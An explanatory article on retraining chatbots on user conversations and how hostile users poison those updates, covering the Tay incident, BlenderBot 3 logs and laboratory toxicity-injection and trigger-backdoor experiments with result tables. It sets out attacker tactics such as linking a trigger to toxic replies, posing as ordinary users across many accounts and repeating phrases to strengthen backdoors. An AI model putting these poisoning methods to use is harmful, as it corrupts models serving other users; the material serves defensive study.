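# Training chatbots on live user conversations, and how hostile users can poison the updates

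## How a chatbot is trained on conversations with its users

Dialogue-based learning means periodically retraining a chatbot on its recent conversations with users. The operator (the company or research group that runs the chatbot) stores what people write, turns the logs into training examples, trains the model further on them and replaces the old version with the new one. This costs less than paying crowdworkers to write training conversations, and what crowdworkers write tends to differ from what people say when they choose to talk to a chatbot.

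Training a chatbot on conversations with its users lets strangers write part of the training set. Poisoning means placing material in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. A hostile user is a person or automated account that chats with the bot as any other user would, but aims to poison its next update. Hostile users can do this through ordinary conversation, without access to the operator's computers, as Microsoft found with its Twitter chatbot Tay.

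### One update cycle

A chatbot of this kind is a language model, a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means adjusting an existing model's weights further on a new, usually much smaller, set of examples.

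An update cycle is one round of collecting conversations, screening them, training on them and releasing the new model. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) built such a cycle in the laboratory to attack it. The steps below follow their pipeline and include the screening and testing that a public service would need.

1. The operator logs conversation threads between the chatbot and its users.
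2. A script cuts each thread into context-response pairs. The response is a single message, and the context is the last few turns before it (three turns, in this pipeline).
3. The operator screens the pairs. A content filter accepts or rejects a pair by its text alone; a user-level filter also weighs the other messages or labels from the same user.
4. The operator fine-tunes the chatbot on the pairs that remain.
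5. The operator tests the new model and releases it, and its conversations supply the next cycle.

In a ten-turn thread that the chatbot starts, the user writes turns 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each of these is the response in one of five context-response pairs. The context for turn 6, for example, is turns 3, 4 and 5. The chatbot's own turns appear only in contexts. Most user messages appear in two pairs, as turn 4 does: it is the response in one pair and part of the context in the next. Weeks and colleagues generated 24,000 ten-turn threads for each chatbot they studied, which gave them 120,000 pairs per chatbot. They used other chatbots as the users because human volunteers on that scale would have cost too much and raised ethical problems.

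Fine-tuning then makes the logged responses more probable. For a pair with context *c* and response *r*, training adjusts the weights θ of the model *M* so as to increase

$$\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token the user wrote, given the context and the earlier tokens of the response. For example, if the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 to the three tokens of a reply, the sum (in natural logarithms) is about −2.4. If training raises the middle probability to 0.6, the sum rises to about −1.3, and the model is more likely to produce that reply in that context.

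The training calculation does not depend on who wrote a reply or whether it was true or decent. If an abusive message passes the screening, training adjusts the weights to make that message more likely, by the same rule as for a friendly one.

An attacker may want the chatbot to give bad answers to as many inputs as possible, or may want to plant a backdoor, which is trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger. A chatbot with a backdoor can look normal in every conversation that lacks the trigger, so the backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing. In experiments on toxic language, the measure of the attacker's effort is the injection rate, the share of conversation threads that contain at least one poisoned message. The measure of the damage is the response toxicity rate, the share of test inputs to which the chatbot gives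 a toxic reply. Defences have to account for an adaptive attacker, who knows that a defence exists and shapes the poisoned material to get past it.

### Why the model imitates the user

The rule that only the user's turns serve as responses goes back to early experiments at Facebook. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot". They first trained it on conversations between humans and then had crowdworkers chat with it. After each user message, a separate model estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.5, the user's message became a new response to imitate. If it was below 0.5, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and the user's answer became a different type of training example. The team periodically retrained the chatbot on everything collected so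 far.

Training on user conversations improved the chatbot's choice of replies, most of all when it had few human-to-human examples to start from. In the test, the chatbot had to pick the right reply out of twenty candidates. A chatbot trained on 20,000 human-to-human examples picked correctly 30.3% of the time, which rose to 39.7% after training with an additional 60,000 imitation examples and 60,000 corrections. The gain was only 1.6 points for a chatbot that started with 131,000 human-to-human examples.

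Hancock and colleagues also trained the chatbot to imitate its own replies. Adding 33,000 of these replies to the smaller training set lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%. Accuracy still fell, to 22.7%, when they added only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the user. Training a model on its own output reinforces its mistakes, whereas people tend to write something sensible even in reply to nonsense.

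A year later, *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on the public in a free fantasy role-playing game, where each player took a character and talked with another character played by the model. More than 13,000 people played. The first model learned only from crowdworkers' dialogue. The second added 50,982 examples from the first model's games, and the third added 180,010 more from the second's. Over the three rounds, accuracy at picking a player's actual reply from twenty candidates rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then to 87.6%. Including advertising to recruit players, each line of dialogue cost about a fifth as much as a line from crowdworkers.

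Results from the game confirmed that it is better to train a chatbot on the human's words than on the model's. Training on players' lines gave 86.05% accuracy on a validation set drawn from the game, while training on the model's lines gave 73.96%. Shuster and colleagues treated the players' lines as correct answers because they assumed that a sufficiently engaged human writes good ones. That assumption fails for hostile users, who are engaged but write bad answers.

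Hostile users could do little harm in either experiment, because both chatbots chose their replies from a fixed list instead of composing them. In the game, the team checked the entire list for offensive language beforehand and ran a safety classifier on both the players' messages and the chatbot's. A hostile player could at most have influenced which of the checked lines the chatbot chose. Current chatbots compose their answers token by token, so there is no list of replies to check beforehand.

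Both teams also looked at the mildest form of screening. Hancock and colleagues left out user messages such as "What are you talking about?" because they are poor examples for a chatbot to imitate. Putting them back lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with the smaller training set and 0.6 points with the larger.

The quality of a screen depends on its precision, the share of rejected examples that were truly bad, and its recall, the share of bad examples that it rejected. In that experiment, a handful of hand-written text patterns for annoyed users reached a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.27, so they missed almost three quarters of the messages they were meant to find. A classifier trained on 1,000 examples reached 0.84 on both measures. With 40,000 labelled examples, its precision rose to 0.96 and its recall stayed at 0.84, so it rejected fewer good messages but caught no more bad ones.

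Precision and recall also matter when a classifier measures damage instead of screening data. Weeks and colleagues tuned the classifier they used to measure toxicity for precision, and it reached 95.8% precision and 65.9% recall. The classifier misses about a third of toxic sentences, so it will tend to understate how toxic a poisoned chatbot has become.

Discarding conversations can also reduce accuracy. In the role-playing game, Shuster and colleagues scored every episode by how well the player had acted the part, then tried training without the worst ones. Accuracy fell from 87.06% to 86.69% when they dropped the lowest band, and to 85.38% when they dropped more, so even poorly acted episodes had been useful for training. An operator who guards against poisoning by discarding everything doubtful should expect to lose some of the benefit of retraining.

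### Words, votes and reactions

Imitation trains a chatbot on its users' own messages, which are the richest signal an operator has because each one is a complete example that nobody has to label. This suits a chatbot that plays the same role as its user, as in small talk or a role-playing game, but it suits an assistant badly. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *BlenderBot 3* that people who treat a chatbot as an assistant do not want it to treat them as one. A model that imitated the message "fix this formula" would learn to make such requests instead of fulfilling them.

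Users can vote on a chatbot's answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the operator can then train on that answer. The usual method is preference tuning, which trains a model to make approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. This relaxes the rule against training on the chatbot's own turns, because the verdict comes from outside the model. Votes are good for finding out which of several fluent, plausible answers people prefer. However, a thumbs down on a page of text doesn't show which sentence was at fault, and many users never vote.

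A user who is unhappy with an answer often reacts by correcting it, complaining, or asking for the same thing again. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method for training on these follow-ups. The method splits a conversation into triples of the history so far, the chatbot's answer, and the user's next message. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method shows the model that complaint and recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer. Training then makes the model less likely to produce the tokens whose probability fell. The user's reaction therefore helps locate the fault within the answer, which a vote cannot do, and it takes no extra effort from the user. Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, already trains on users' reactions in production.

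Some conversations also lack a user reaction to learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues started with roughly 20,000 real conversations, and about 6,000 of them ended after a single answer. The other 14,000 yielded around 50,000 triples.

A chatbot can learn more from a failed reply by asking the user for a correction, as the self-feeding chatbot did. Hancock and colleagues found that 20,000 of these corrections helped the chatbot about as much as 60,000 messages it learned to imitate, even though only 53% of a sample of 200 corrections were lines it could have used verbatim. The rest were suggestions, instructions or lists of options. The corrections were valuable because each one addressed a reply that had apparently gone wrong.

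### What the large providers say in 2026

The largest chatbot services train on their users' conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* adds that sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Under the October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, training depends on a setting called Keep activity. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, training depends on the user's permission, under a privacy policy change that took effect on 8 October 2025.

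| Provider | Ordinary consumer chats | Feedback on an answer | Chats the provider leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train models unless the user opts out | The entire conversation may train models, even after an opt-out | Temporary Chat; business and API use, unless the customer opts in |
| Google | Train models while Keep activity is on | With Keep activity off, Google also takes in the last 24 hours of chats | Temporary chats |
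| Anthropic | May train models if the user allows it; chats flagged for safety review may train safety models | Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it | Incognito chats |

When a user votes on a response, the vote can add the conversation's text to the training set along with the rating, even if the user had otherwise opted out. Opt-out settings protect users who don't want their conversations used for training, but they don't stop hostile users from contributing text.

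Some of the privacy measures may make screening harder. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that chats are detached from the user's ID before the company uses them, and Anthropic does not combine a user's feedback with that user's other conversations. These are good privacy practices, but a user-level filter has to know which messages came from the same account. It would have to run before the operator removes the IDs, or use a pseudonym that stays with the messages afterward.

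OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages cover permission to train on conversations but give no retraining schedule or training method. Outsiders cannot tell from them whether a thumbs up acts as a reward or only flags a conversation for attention. Google discloses a little more. Its human reviewers assess whether answers in a subset of chats were low in quality, inaccurate or harmful, and they suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. When a suggested answer becomes the training target, the user has supplied the context and a trained reviewer has written the response. This removes the user's most direct way to poison the model, but it requires a great deal of human labour.

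### What changes the weights and what does not

Scheduled training changes the weights, so it affects everyone who talks to the new model. A chatbot can also adapt within a session without any training. If a user tells it that it has used the wrong format, it will often get the format right on the next try, because the complaint is now part of the text it reads. This doesn't change the weights, so the correction doesn't carry over to a new session without that text.

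The weights can also be updated during a session. The live version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method adjusts the model after each user message. The BlenderBot 3 team kept to a schedule of successive large batches. Batches leave time between collection and training, which an operator needs to screen the data. Early evidence suggests that shorter cycles improve the model only slightly. When Hancock and colleagues retrained halfway through collecting 40,000 corrections, accuracy was 0.4 points higher than when they collected all the corrections from one model. For messages the model was trained to imitate, fresh data was no better than older data.

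Stored memory is separate from training. BlenderBot 3 could reduce a user's remark to a line such as "I have a black cat", save it as text and supply it to the model later. Google offers a memory summary that eligible users can view, edit and delete. A false entry can spoil the answers that one person gets, but it can be deleted. Deleting a conversation from the logs does not remove its influence from the weights of a model already trained on it because, as Anthropic explains, a trained model does not look things up in its original training data.

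An adapter restores some of that reversibility. It is a small set of extra weights that the operator trains while the main model's weights stay fixed. It changes the chatbot's behaviour as other fine-tuning does, and bad data poisons it in the same way. But the operator can keep the adapter in a separate file and remove it to undo those changes.

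## What a hostile user can and cannot control

Before collecting any conversations, an operator should write down a threat model, which is a description of who might attack the system, what they want, what they know, and what they can and cannot change. The US standards agency NIST similarly classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

A hostile user has the same capabilities as any other user:

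| Part of the update cycle | What the hostile user controls | What the hostile user does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Their own messages, when they send them, and how many accounts they use | Other users' messages; the chatbot's replies, except by steering them |
| Votes | Their own votes | Other users' votes |
| Screening | How closely their messages resemble acceptable ones | The filters and their thresholds |
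| Training and release | Nothing directly | The training method, the schedule and the tests |

### One side of the conversation

In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker can write complete training examples, pairing any question with any answer. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes adversaries who modify a dataset or its labels by tampering with the supply chain or after gaining access to the system.

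A hostile user who can only chat has less freedom. For example, in the pipeline that Weeks and colleagues built, a user who plans to poison turn 6 can't be sure what the chatbot will write in turn 5, so they can't determine in advance the context in which the model will learn to give the poisoned response. Other users' conversations also dilute the poisoned ones.

Having to type messages does little to limit a hostile user, because software can do it. Weeks and colleagues used automated agents as their hostile users, with no human supervision needed. The number of accounts one person can open is a more important limit, and the operator has some control over it.

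The operator should assume that hostile users know the chatbot learns from conversations, since the large providers say so on their help pages. They may also know something about the filter. Weeks and colleagues tested, among other filters, Perspective API, a publicly available toxicity classifier that hostile users can consult as easily as operators can. The date of the next update is harder to find out, and a user who doesn't know it has to keep contributing over a long period to be reasonably sure of reaching a training set.

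### Two aims and two settings

An attacker who aims for general degradation (worse answers for everyone) can't choose which questions get bad answers. The damage shows up on ordinary inputs, so the operator has a fair chance of noticing it before release. A backdoor gives the attacker more control and is harder for the operator to notice.

A backdoor's usefulness to a hostile user depends on where the chatbot talks to people. In a private chat, the hostile user is not there to type the trigger, so it has to be something the intended victims are likely to type themselves without knowing its effect. Weeks and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that bullies users when they express certain political beliefs. Tests for backdoors in a private chatbot should therefore cover ordinary phrases and topics, especially those associated with particular groups of people.

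In an open forum such as Reddit, several people take part in the same conversation with the chatbot. A hostile user can type the trigger and everyone else can read the reply, so the trigger can even be a phrase that nobody else would ever use. A hostile user can also benefit from a public attack that doesn't change the model, because a screenshot of a single offensive reply can spread.

### Posing as normal

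Poisoned messages have no effect unless they reach the training set, so a hostile user has good reason to resemble other users. Most of their messages can be ordinary conversation. They can make the harmful ones mild enough that none stands out when a filter checks each message separately, and they can avoid sending more messages from any one account than a typical user would.

On a real service, an attacker with many accounts would need to send little from each one. BlenderBot 3 was a research chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 of its conversations from the first fifteen weeks. Poisoning 1% of them would have taken about 2,300 conversations. An attacker with 100 accounts could have produced these with one or two conversations per account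 per week, which a limit on messages per account would not have caught.

Users sent about 2.46 million messages in those conversations but cast only about 107,000 votes. A user could therefore have supplied 1% of all votes by casting roughly 1,100, while supplying 1% of user messages would have taken roughly 25,000. An operator that trains on votes should watch for accounts that cast far more votes than most.

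Hostile users can also mix good contributions with bad ones. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated several kinds of "troll" to test defences. Each simulated user supplied about ten messages and labelled each one safe or unsafe:

- A part-time troll sends ordinary messages and gives the wrong label to some of them, 80% in the main experiments.
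- A master troll also gives wrong labels, but sends messages that are hard to judge, such as offensive text without any swear words.
- A safe troll labels everything safe, and an unsafe troll labels everything unsafe.
- A gaslight troll sends only unsafe messages of the difficult kind and labels them all safe.
- A lazy troll labels some messages at random, as a careless person might.

A single label says little about whether a user is a safe troll, who calls every message safe. Only 10% of the messages in the pool that Ju and colleagues used were unsafe. A safe troll who labelled ten messages drawn at random from that pool would be wrong about one of them on average, and an honest user could easily make the same mistake. The researchers assumed these behaviours for their test. A defence may have to handle them, but the test doesn't measure how often real users act this way.

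### What happened to Tay

Tay is the best-known case of hostile users making a chatbot offensive, though how much of its behaviour came from learning is uncertain. Microsoft launched it on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. By that evening it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline shortly after midnight.

Microsoft's statements do not settle whether learning from users caused Tay's failure. Ingram (2016), in *Fortune*, quotes the company as saying of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which suggests that learning was at fault. In a comment to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, the company instead blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft later attributed the failure to a "critical oversight for this specific attack" in its blog post *Learning from Tay's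 introduction*. According to Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a personal blog by someone with experience in software development, the post did not acknowledge that users had exploited a hidden feature.

That feature was a command, "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever the user wrote next. Exploring Possibility Space traced its discovery through posts on Twitter and on the message board 4chan, where a discussion of Tay began at 11:00 on launch day. For several hours, people there provoked the chatbot more or less at random. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered the command by accident, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan for using it.

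The blogger first wrote that the repeated text had entered Tay's language system and was resurfacing in other conversations. He then looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim. As far as he could tell, Tay had repeated the text once, on command, and people had then spread screenshots. He had no access to Tay's code or training records, so he could not rule out that Tay had learned the text.

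The Verge searched Tay's tweets, which numbered more than 96,000, and likewise found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to say. In the same article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, The Verge reported that Tay also made some strange remarks without being told to. For example, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

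The Gervais reply shows that Tay could produce something offensive on its own, but not that hostile users had taught it to. A language program built from a lot of public text can combine familiar names and ideas in foolish ways before it has talked to any users. The blogger also thought the reply looked like an ordinary generation error.

Other accounts give learning a larger role. A 2019 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, also in the AI Incident Database, describes the repeat function, but also offensive language that Tay had absorbed and used unprompted. MITRE's case record, as copied by PromptRiskDB, treats the repeat function as a way to skew the data that Tay learned from. Both explanations are plausible, since Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations. An investigator would need the training logs, or at least a comparison of Tay's answers before and after an update, to confirm either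 one. Weeks and colleagues count Tay as a real case of toxicity injection, but note that little technical information about the incident is available.

Tay's repeat function probably produced many of the worst posts, and it is unknown how much learning contributed. Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users will organise within hours and share any weakness they find, but much weaker evidence that they can change a model's weights.

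A hostile user normally writes only one side of the conversation, but a chatbot that repeats text on request lets them write the other side as well. Training only on the user's turns doesn't fully solve this, because the repeated text still appears in the contexts, and the user's command contains the same offensive words and can itself become a response to imitate. Chatbots that follow instructions can often repeat text without a special repeat function, so an operator should assume that a hostile user can partly dictate the replies.

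Exploring Possibility Space gives a clearer account of a chatbot learning from one abusive user. It quotes a hobbyist whose much smaller bot became racist a day or two after he switched it on. He checked the logs and traced the change to one particularly vitriolic person. Several months of other conversations made the bot less racist, but it still produced an occasional slur. The story is an unverified anecdote from an online forum, and it doesn't show whether the person meant to change the bot or was just being abusive.

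### How people treated BlenderBot 3

The BlenderBot 3 deployment gives a better idea of what an operator will find in its logs. Ju and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge 527 user messages from 81 conversations, using the majority verdict of three people for each message. The crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages to be poor and called 42% of those rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all messages. Most of the other poor messages were off topic or made no sense, according to Shuster and colleagues' breakdown. Crowdworkers found no rude messages among the poor replies from the smaller version of the chatbot.

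These percentages are rough because the sample is small and messages from the same conversation tend to be alike. But results were similar in a larger sample from Xu and colleagues, whose crowdworkers judged 33.6% of 7,172 user messages to be bad and 10.3% to be inappropriate.

Xu and colleagues also tried to separate adversarial conversations from standard ones. They called a conversation adversarial if the chatbot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they describe as relatively arbitrary. About 60,000 conversations, or 26%, met this threshold. They averaged 25 messages, and two flagged messages are enough to make a conversation of that length adversarial. Even in this group, crowdworkers judged only 23.0% of the users' messages inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the standard group.

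None of these figures measures the share of users who were trying to poison the model. The crowdworkers for Ju and colleagues answered the question "Is the last message a good response?", not why someone wrote it. People insult chatbots because they are annoyed, bored or curious, and many of them probably never think about the next training run.

A hostile user also has good reasons to be polite. Teaching a chatbot a false fact doesn't require rudeness, and someone planting a backdoor does better if their account attracts no attention. An operator who treated rudeness as the sign of a hostile user would accuse many harmless people and miss the most careful attackers.

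Rude messages still need screening. Shuster and colleagues found that users who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send more. User-level filters rely on this pattern, and they help against repeated abuse whether or not the user means to poison the training data.

The users' votes were just as hard to interpret. In the data Xu and colleagues analysed, users had marked 2,272 of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate, but crowdworkers judged 45.8% of those messages good. Hostile voting could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not most of it, because the share was not much higher in adversarial conversations (50.0%) than in standard ones (44.0%). Careless voting or honest differences in taste could have produced much the same result.

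## How much damage poisoned messages do

In the laboratory, a single update on poisoned conversations made a small chatbot abusive. How abusive it became depended mainly on how many conversations the attacker had poisoned and whether the next user was rude to it first.

These results come from Weeks and colleagues. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with the first study of deliberately making a deployed chatbot toxic. Their two chatbots were far smaller than current assistants. They made one by fine-tuning BART, a language model with 140 million parameters (weights), on about 13,000 conversations from websites for English learners. The other was an early version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 400 million parameters.

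### One poisoned update

Weeks and colleagues trained each chatbot on 60,000 context-response pairs per update. They did this five times for each attack, with a different random selection of pairs each time, and averaged the results. Other copies of BlenderBot played the ordinary users.

In the attacks meant to make the chatbot worse for everyone, every user message in a poisoned thread was toxic. An injection rate of 1% therefore added about 600 toxic responses to the update, and a rate of 30% added about 18,000.

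In each trial, the researchers gave the updated chatbot 1,000 clean inputs from a collection of friendly small talk and 1,000 toxic ones. To make the test hard, they took the toxic inputs from Reddit threads in which one toxic comment had provoked another. They tried three ways of producing the hostile messages, and the table gives the response toxicity rate for the most damaging one.

| Injection rate | BART, clean inputs | BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, clean inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
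|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 13.78% | 0.20% | 4.74% |
| 5% | 0.98% | 24.26% | 1.14% | 22.74% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 31.78% |
| 20% | 12.22% | 52.90% | 5.60% | 39.22% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 43.22% |
| 40% | 35.40% | 66.54% | 8.70% | 45.64% |

At a 1% injection rate, the chatbots almost never gave a toxic reply to a clean input. BART's rate of 0.12% amounts to six toxic replies in 5,000. BlenderBot's 0.20% amounts to ten, compared with two when its training data wasn't poisoned, and a difference that small could be partly chance. An operator who tested this BART chatbot on 1,000 clean inputs would see no toxic replies about 30% of the time. The *Systematic Review* calls the attack unstealthy because toxic output is immediately apparent, which is true at an injection rate of 30% but not at 1%.

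Users who send toxic messages would notice the damage much sooner than other users. With 1% of threads poisoned, BART gave toxic replies to 13.78% of toxic inputs, about twenty times the rate without poisoning.

Weeks and colleagues attribute the low rates on clean inputs to the chatbots' earlier training, which was mostly on non-toxic conversations. How the pipeline splits threads into training pairs probably matters too. When all five of the user's messages in a thread are toxic, only the first has a clean context. The other four have an earlier toxic message in their context, so four of the five poisoned pairs teach the chatbot to give toxic replies in conversations that are already toxic.

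The remaining fifth is rare in the training data. At a 1% injection rate, about 0.2% of clean contexts there lead to a toxic response, and at 30%, 7.9% do. BlenderBot's highest toxicity rates on clean inputs were almost the same, at 0.20% and 7.60%. The match may be partly luck, since the classifier that measured toxicity makes mistakes. BART's 21.98% is far higher than 7.9%, so BART must have generalized the abuse to contexts where the training data seldom contained it.

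An attacker would struggle to reach the higher injection rates on a busy service. In the BlenderBot 3 deployment, a rate of 30% would have taken about 68,000 poisoned conversations.

### Rude replies that fit the conversation

The three attacks differed in where the hostile messages came from. In one, the agents sent random insults from an existing collection. In another, a chatbot trained to be toxic wrote replies to the conversation so far. In the third, a general-purpose language model prompted to be rude wrote the replies.

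A toxic reply that fits the conversation should be easier for a chatbot to learn than a random insult. If the chatbot mentions its new bicycle, for example, a user might mock the bicycle or send an insult that could follow any message. The context already makes words about bicycles likely, so to imitate the mockery the model mainly has to learn to make a relevant remark hostile, which it can then do with other topics. Random insults are hard to predict from the context, so the model has to learn them more or less one by one.

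The results only partly support this explanation. At a 30% injection rate, the trained toxic chatbot raised BART's response toxicity rate on clean inputs to 21.98%, while random insults raised it to 1.52%. But the instructed language model also wrote replies that fitted the conversation, and its messages raised the rate to only 1.96%. On toxic inputs, its messages led to a lower toxicity rate than random insults did (31.34% compared with 38.16%).

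At low injection rates, how well the poisoned messages fit the conversation made no visible difference. At a 1% injection rate, random insults did the most damage to BART on toxic inputs. It gave toxic replies to 13.78% of those inputs, compared with 13.60% when the instructed model wrote the poisoned messages and 9.58% when the trained chatbot did. The trained chatbot's messages did the most damage only at 10%.

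Something besides fit must have helped the trained chatbot. Like the victim, it was built on BART, so its sentences may have been easy for the victim to imitate. It had also learned from Reddit, the source of the toxic test inputs, although this can't explain its success on clean ones. Weeks and colleagues say only that its messages are "likely" more learnable because they reflect the context better. They could have tested this by pairing the same toxic replies with the wrong conversations and comparing the damage.

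### Backdoors and repetition

To plant a backdoor, the hostile agent sent a harmless message containing the trigger, let the chatbot answer, and then sent a toxic message. The chatbot was then trained to imitate the toxic message as a response to the earlier conversation, which included the trigger. An attacker who writes only one side of a conversation can therefore link a trigger to a toxic reply.

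In each poisoned thread, two of the user's five messages contained the trigger and two were toxic. The researchers compared an agent that wrote varied toxic messages with one that tended to reuse its phrases. The table below shows how often the updated chatbots gave toxic replies to harmless inputs containing the trigger.

| Injection rate | BART, varied messages | BART, repetitive messages | BlenderBot, varied messages | BlenderBot, repetitive messages |
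|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.38% | 0.34% | 7.44% |
| 5% | 48.80% | 68.34% | 8.06% | 28.40% |
| 10% | 74.82% | 81.56% | 6.48% | 70.58% |
| 20% | 86.04% | 97.20% | 2.50% | 97.20% |
| 30% | 89.62% | 97.02% | 2.18% | 99.50% |

Repeating the same phrases after the trigger made the backdoor stronger in both chatbots, and in BlenderBot the backdoor's strength depended almost entirely on this repetition. Each repeated example raises the probability of the same few strings of words, while varied messages spread that effect over many sentences.

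An operator can search the logs for phrases that recur across conversations. Weeks and colleagues measured the longest stretch of text shared by random pairs of hostile messages, and it was generally longer for the repetitive agent. An attacker therefore has to choose between a weaker backdoor and messages that are easier to find.

It is unclear how much this trade-off helps the operator. The researchers say an attacker who sent one toxic message over and over would be trivial to catch, but their repetitive agent was less repetitive than that, and they didn't test whether a search for duplicates would have caught it. They also compared only two levels of repetition, so an attacker might get most of the benefit with less repetition.

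Repetition also made the backdoor harder to notice in the finished chatbot, although it leaves more evidence in the training data. At a 30% injection rate, BART gave toxic replies to 3.28% of inputs without the trigger after training on varied messages, but to 0.30% after training on repetitive ones. Automatic scores for coherence and fluency hardly changed in either case.

More poison didn't always produce a stronger backdoor. With varied messages, BlenderBot's triggered toxicity fell from 8.06% at a 5% injection rate to 2.18% at 30%, a decline that Weeks and colleagues do not explain. Results also varied by chance between trials. With repetitive messages at a 1% injection rate, triggered toxicity averaged 7.44% over five trials with a standard deviation of 11.11 points, so some of the chatbots learned the backdoor much better than others.

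Chatbots are harder to backdoor than classifiers, which sort text into categories, because a backdoored chatbot has to compose a toxic sentence rather than just choose one wrong label. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors in classifiers succeeded more than 99% of the time at a 10% injection rate.

### How far the figures carry over

The response toxicity rates are probably too low because the classifier's recall is only 65.9%, but dividing every rate by 0.659 would not correct them. The classifier flagged 99.5% of BlenderBot's replies after the strongest backdoor attack, which would be impossible if it had missed a third of the toxic ones. It evidently detects some kinds of abuse much better than others.

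The researchers also used this classifier to select the trained chatbot's hostile messages, so it should be good at recognising imitations of them. It may have missed more of the damage from random insults, which people had labelled instead. That would exaggerate the gap between the two attacks, though hardly enough to explain a fourteenfold difference on clean inputs.

A larger uncertainty is that the users were simulated, and real conversations are much less predictable than the simulated ones. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. After an update without poison, BART's perplexity on the simulated conversations was 2.71 and BlenderBot's was 1.79. In *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper mainly about a defence, five of the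 same researchers fine-tuned the same two underlying models on small talk written by people, and the perplexities were 17.42 and 9.24. Weeks and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the simulation affected their attacks.

The simulated users were also more polite than BlenderBot 3's real users, who wrote something inappropriate in about a tenth of their messages. Training on such logs without screening them would teach the chatbot some abuse even without a planned attack. The experiment's 0% row is therefore a cleaner baseline than a public service would have.

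Weeks and colleagues counted poisoned threads, not the accounts that sent them, so their results are the same whether one account sends every poisoned thread or a thousand accounts send a few each.

The experiment also stopped after one update cycle, so it can't show whether the abuse would grow or fade over repeated updates. On a real service, an abusive chatbot would keep talking to people, and some of them would be abusive in return. Their replies could enter the next training set and make the problem worse. Alternatively, a new batch of mostly polite conversations could train the abuse out of it.

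Cheruvu and colleagues reproduced the one-cycle result on BART with the original code and data, using a version of the attack in which the attacker rewords toxic messages to evade filters. Without a defence, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 54.78% of toxic inputs and 13.76% of clean ones, compared with 56.80% and 18.74% in 2023. Triggered toxicity from the backdoor was 62.18%, compared with 61.56% in the original results.

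### Why BlenderBot gave fewer toxic replies

BlenderBot's developers had trained it on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality, which Weeks and colleagues suspect made it more resistant to poisoning.

The researchers did not test whether training on curated conversations changes how much abuse a model learns. BlenderBot had nearly three times as many parameters as the BART chatbot, and it talked to different simulated users. BART also learned from eight pairs at a time and BlenderBot from 128, so BART's weights changed about 45,000 times per update, while BlenderBot's changed about 2,800 times, though in larger steps. Any of these differences could have affected how much abuse each model learned. A fair test would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them on the curated conversations, and then poison both in the same way.

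BlenderBot's advantage also depended on the attack. At a 30% injection rate, random insults led the two chatbots to give toxic replies to almost the same share of toxic inputs (38.16% for BART and 36.94% for BlenderBot). Messages from the instructed language model did more damage to BlenderBot than to BART (43.22% compared with 31.34%). Repetitive messages gave BlenderBot a backdoor that worked almost every time.

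BlenderBot resisted subtler kinds of harm even less. Cheruvu and colleagues used two types of toxic replies to poison both models and a larger one. Offensive replies included insults, threats and hate speech. Specialised replies agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a stereotyped opinion, or overlooked signs that a user was in distress. The table shows how often each chatbot gave a toxic reply to a toxic input with no defence in place.

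| Training data | BlenderBot (400 million parameters) | BART (140 million) | LLaMA-2-Chat (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison, offensive test | 4.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| 30% offensive poison | 14.2% | 22.8% | 50.8% |
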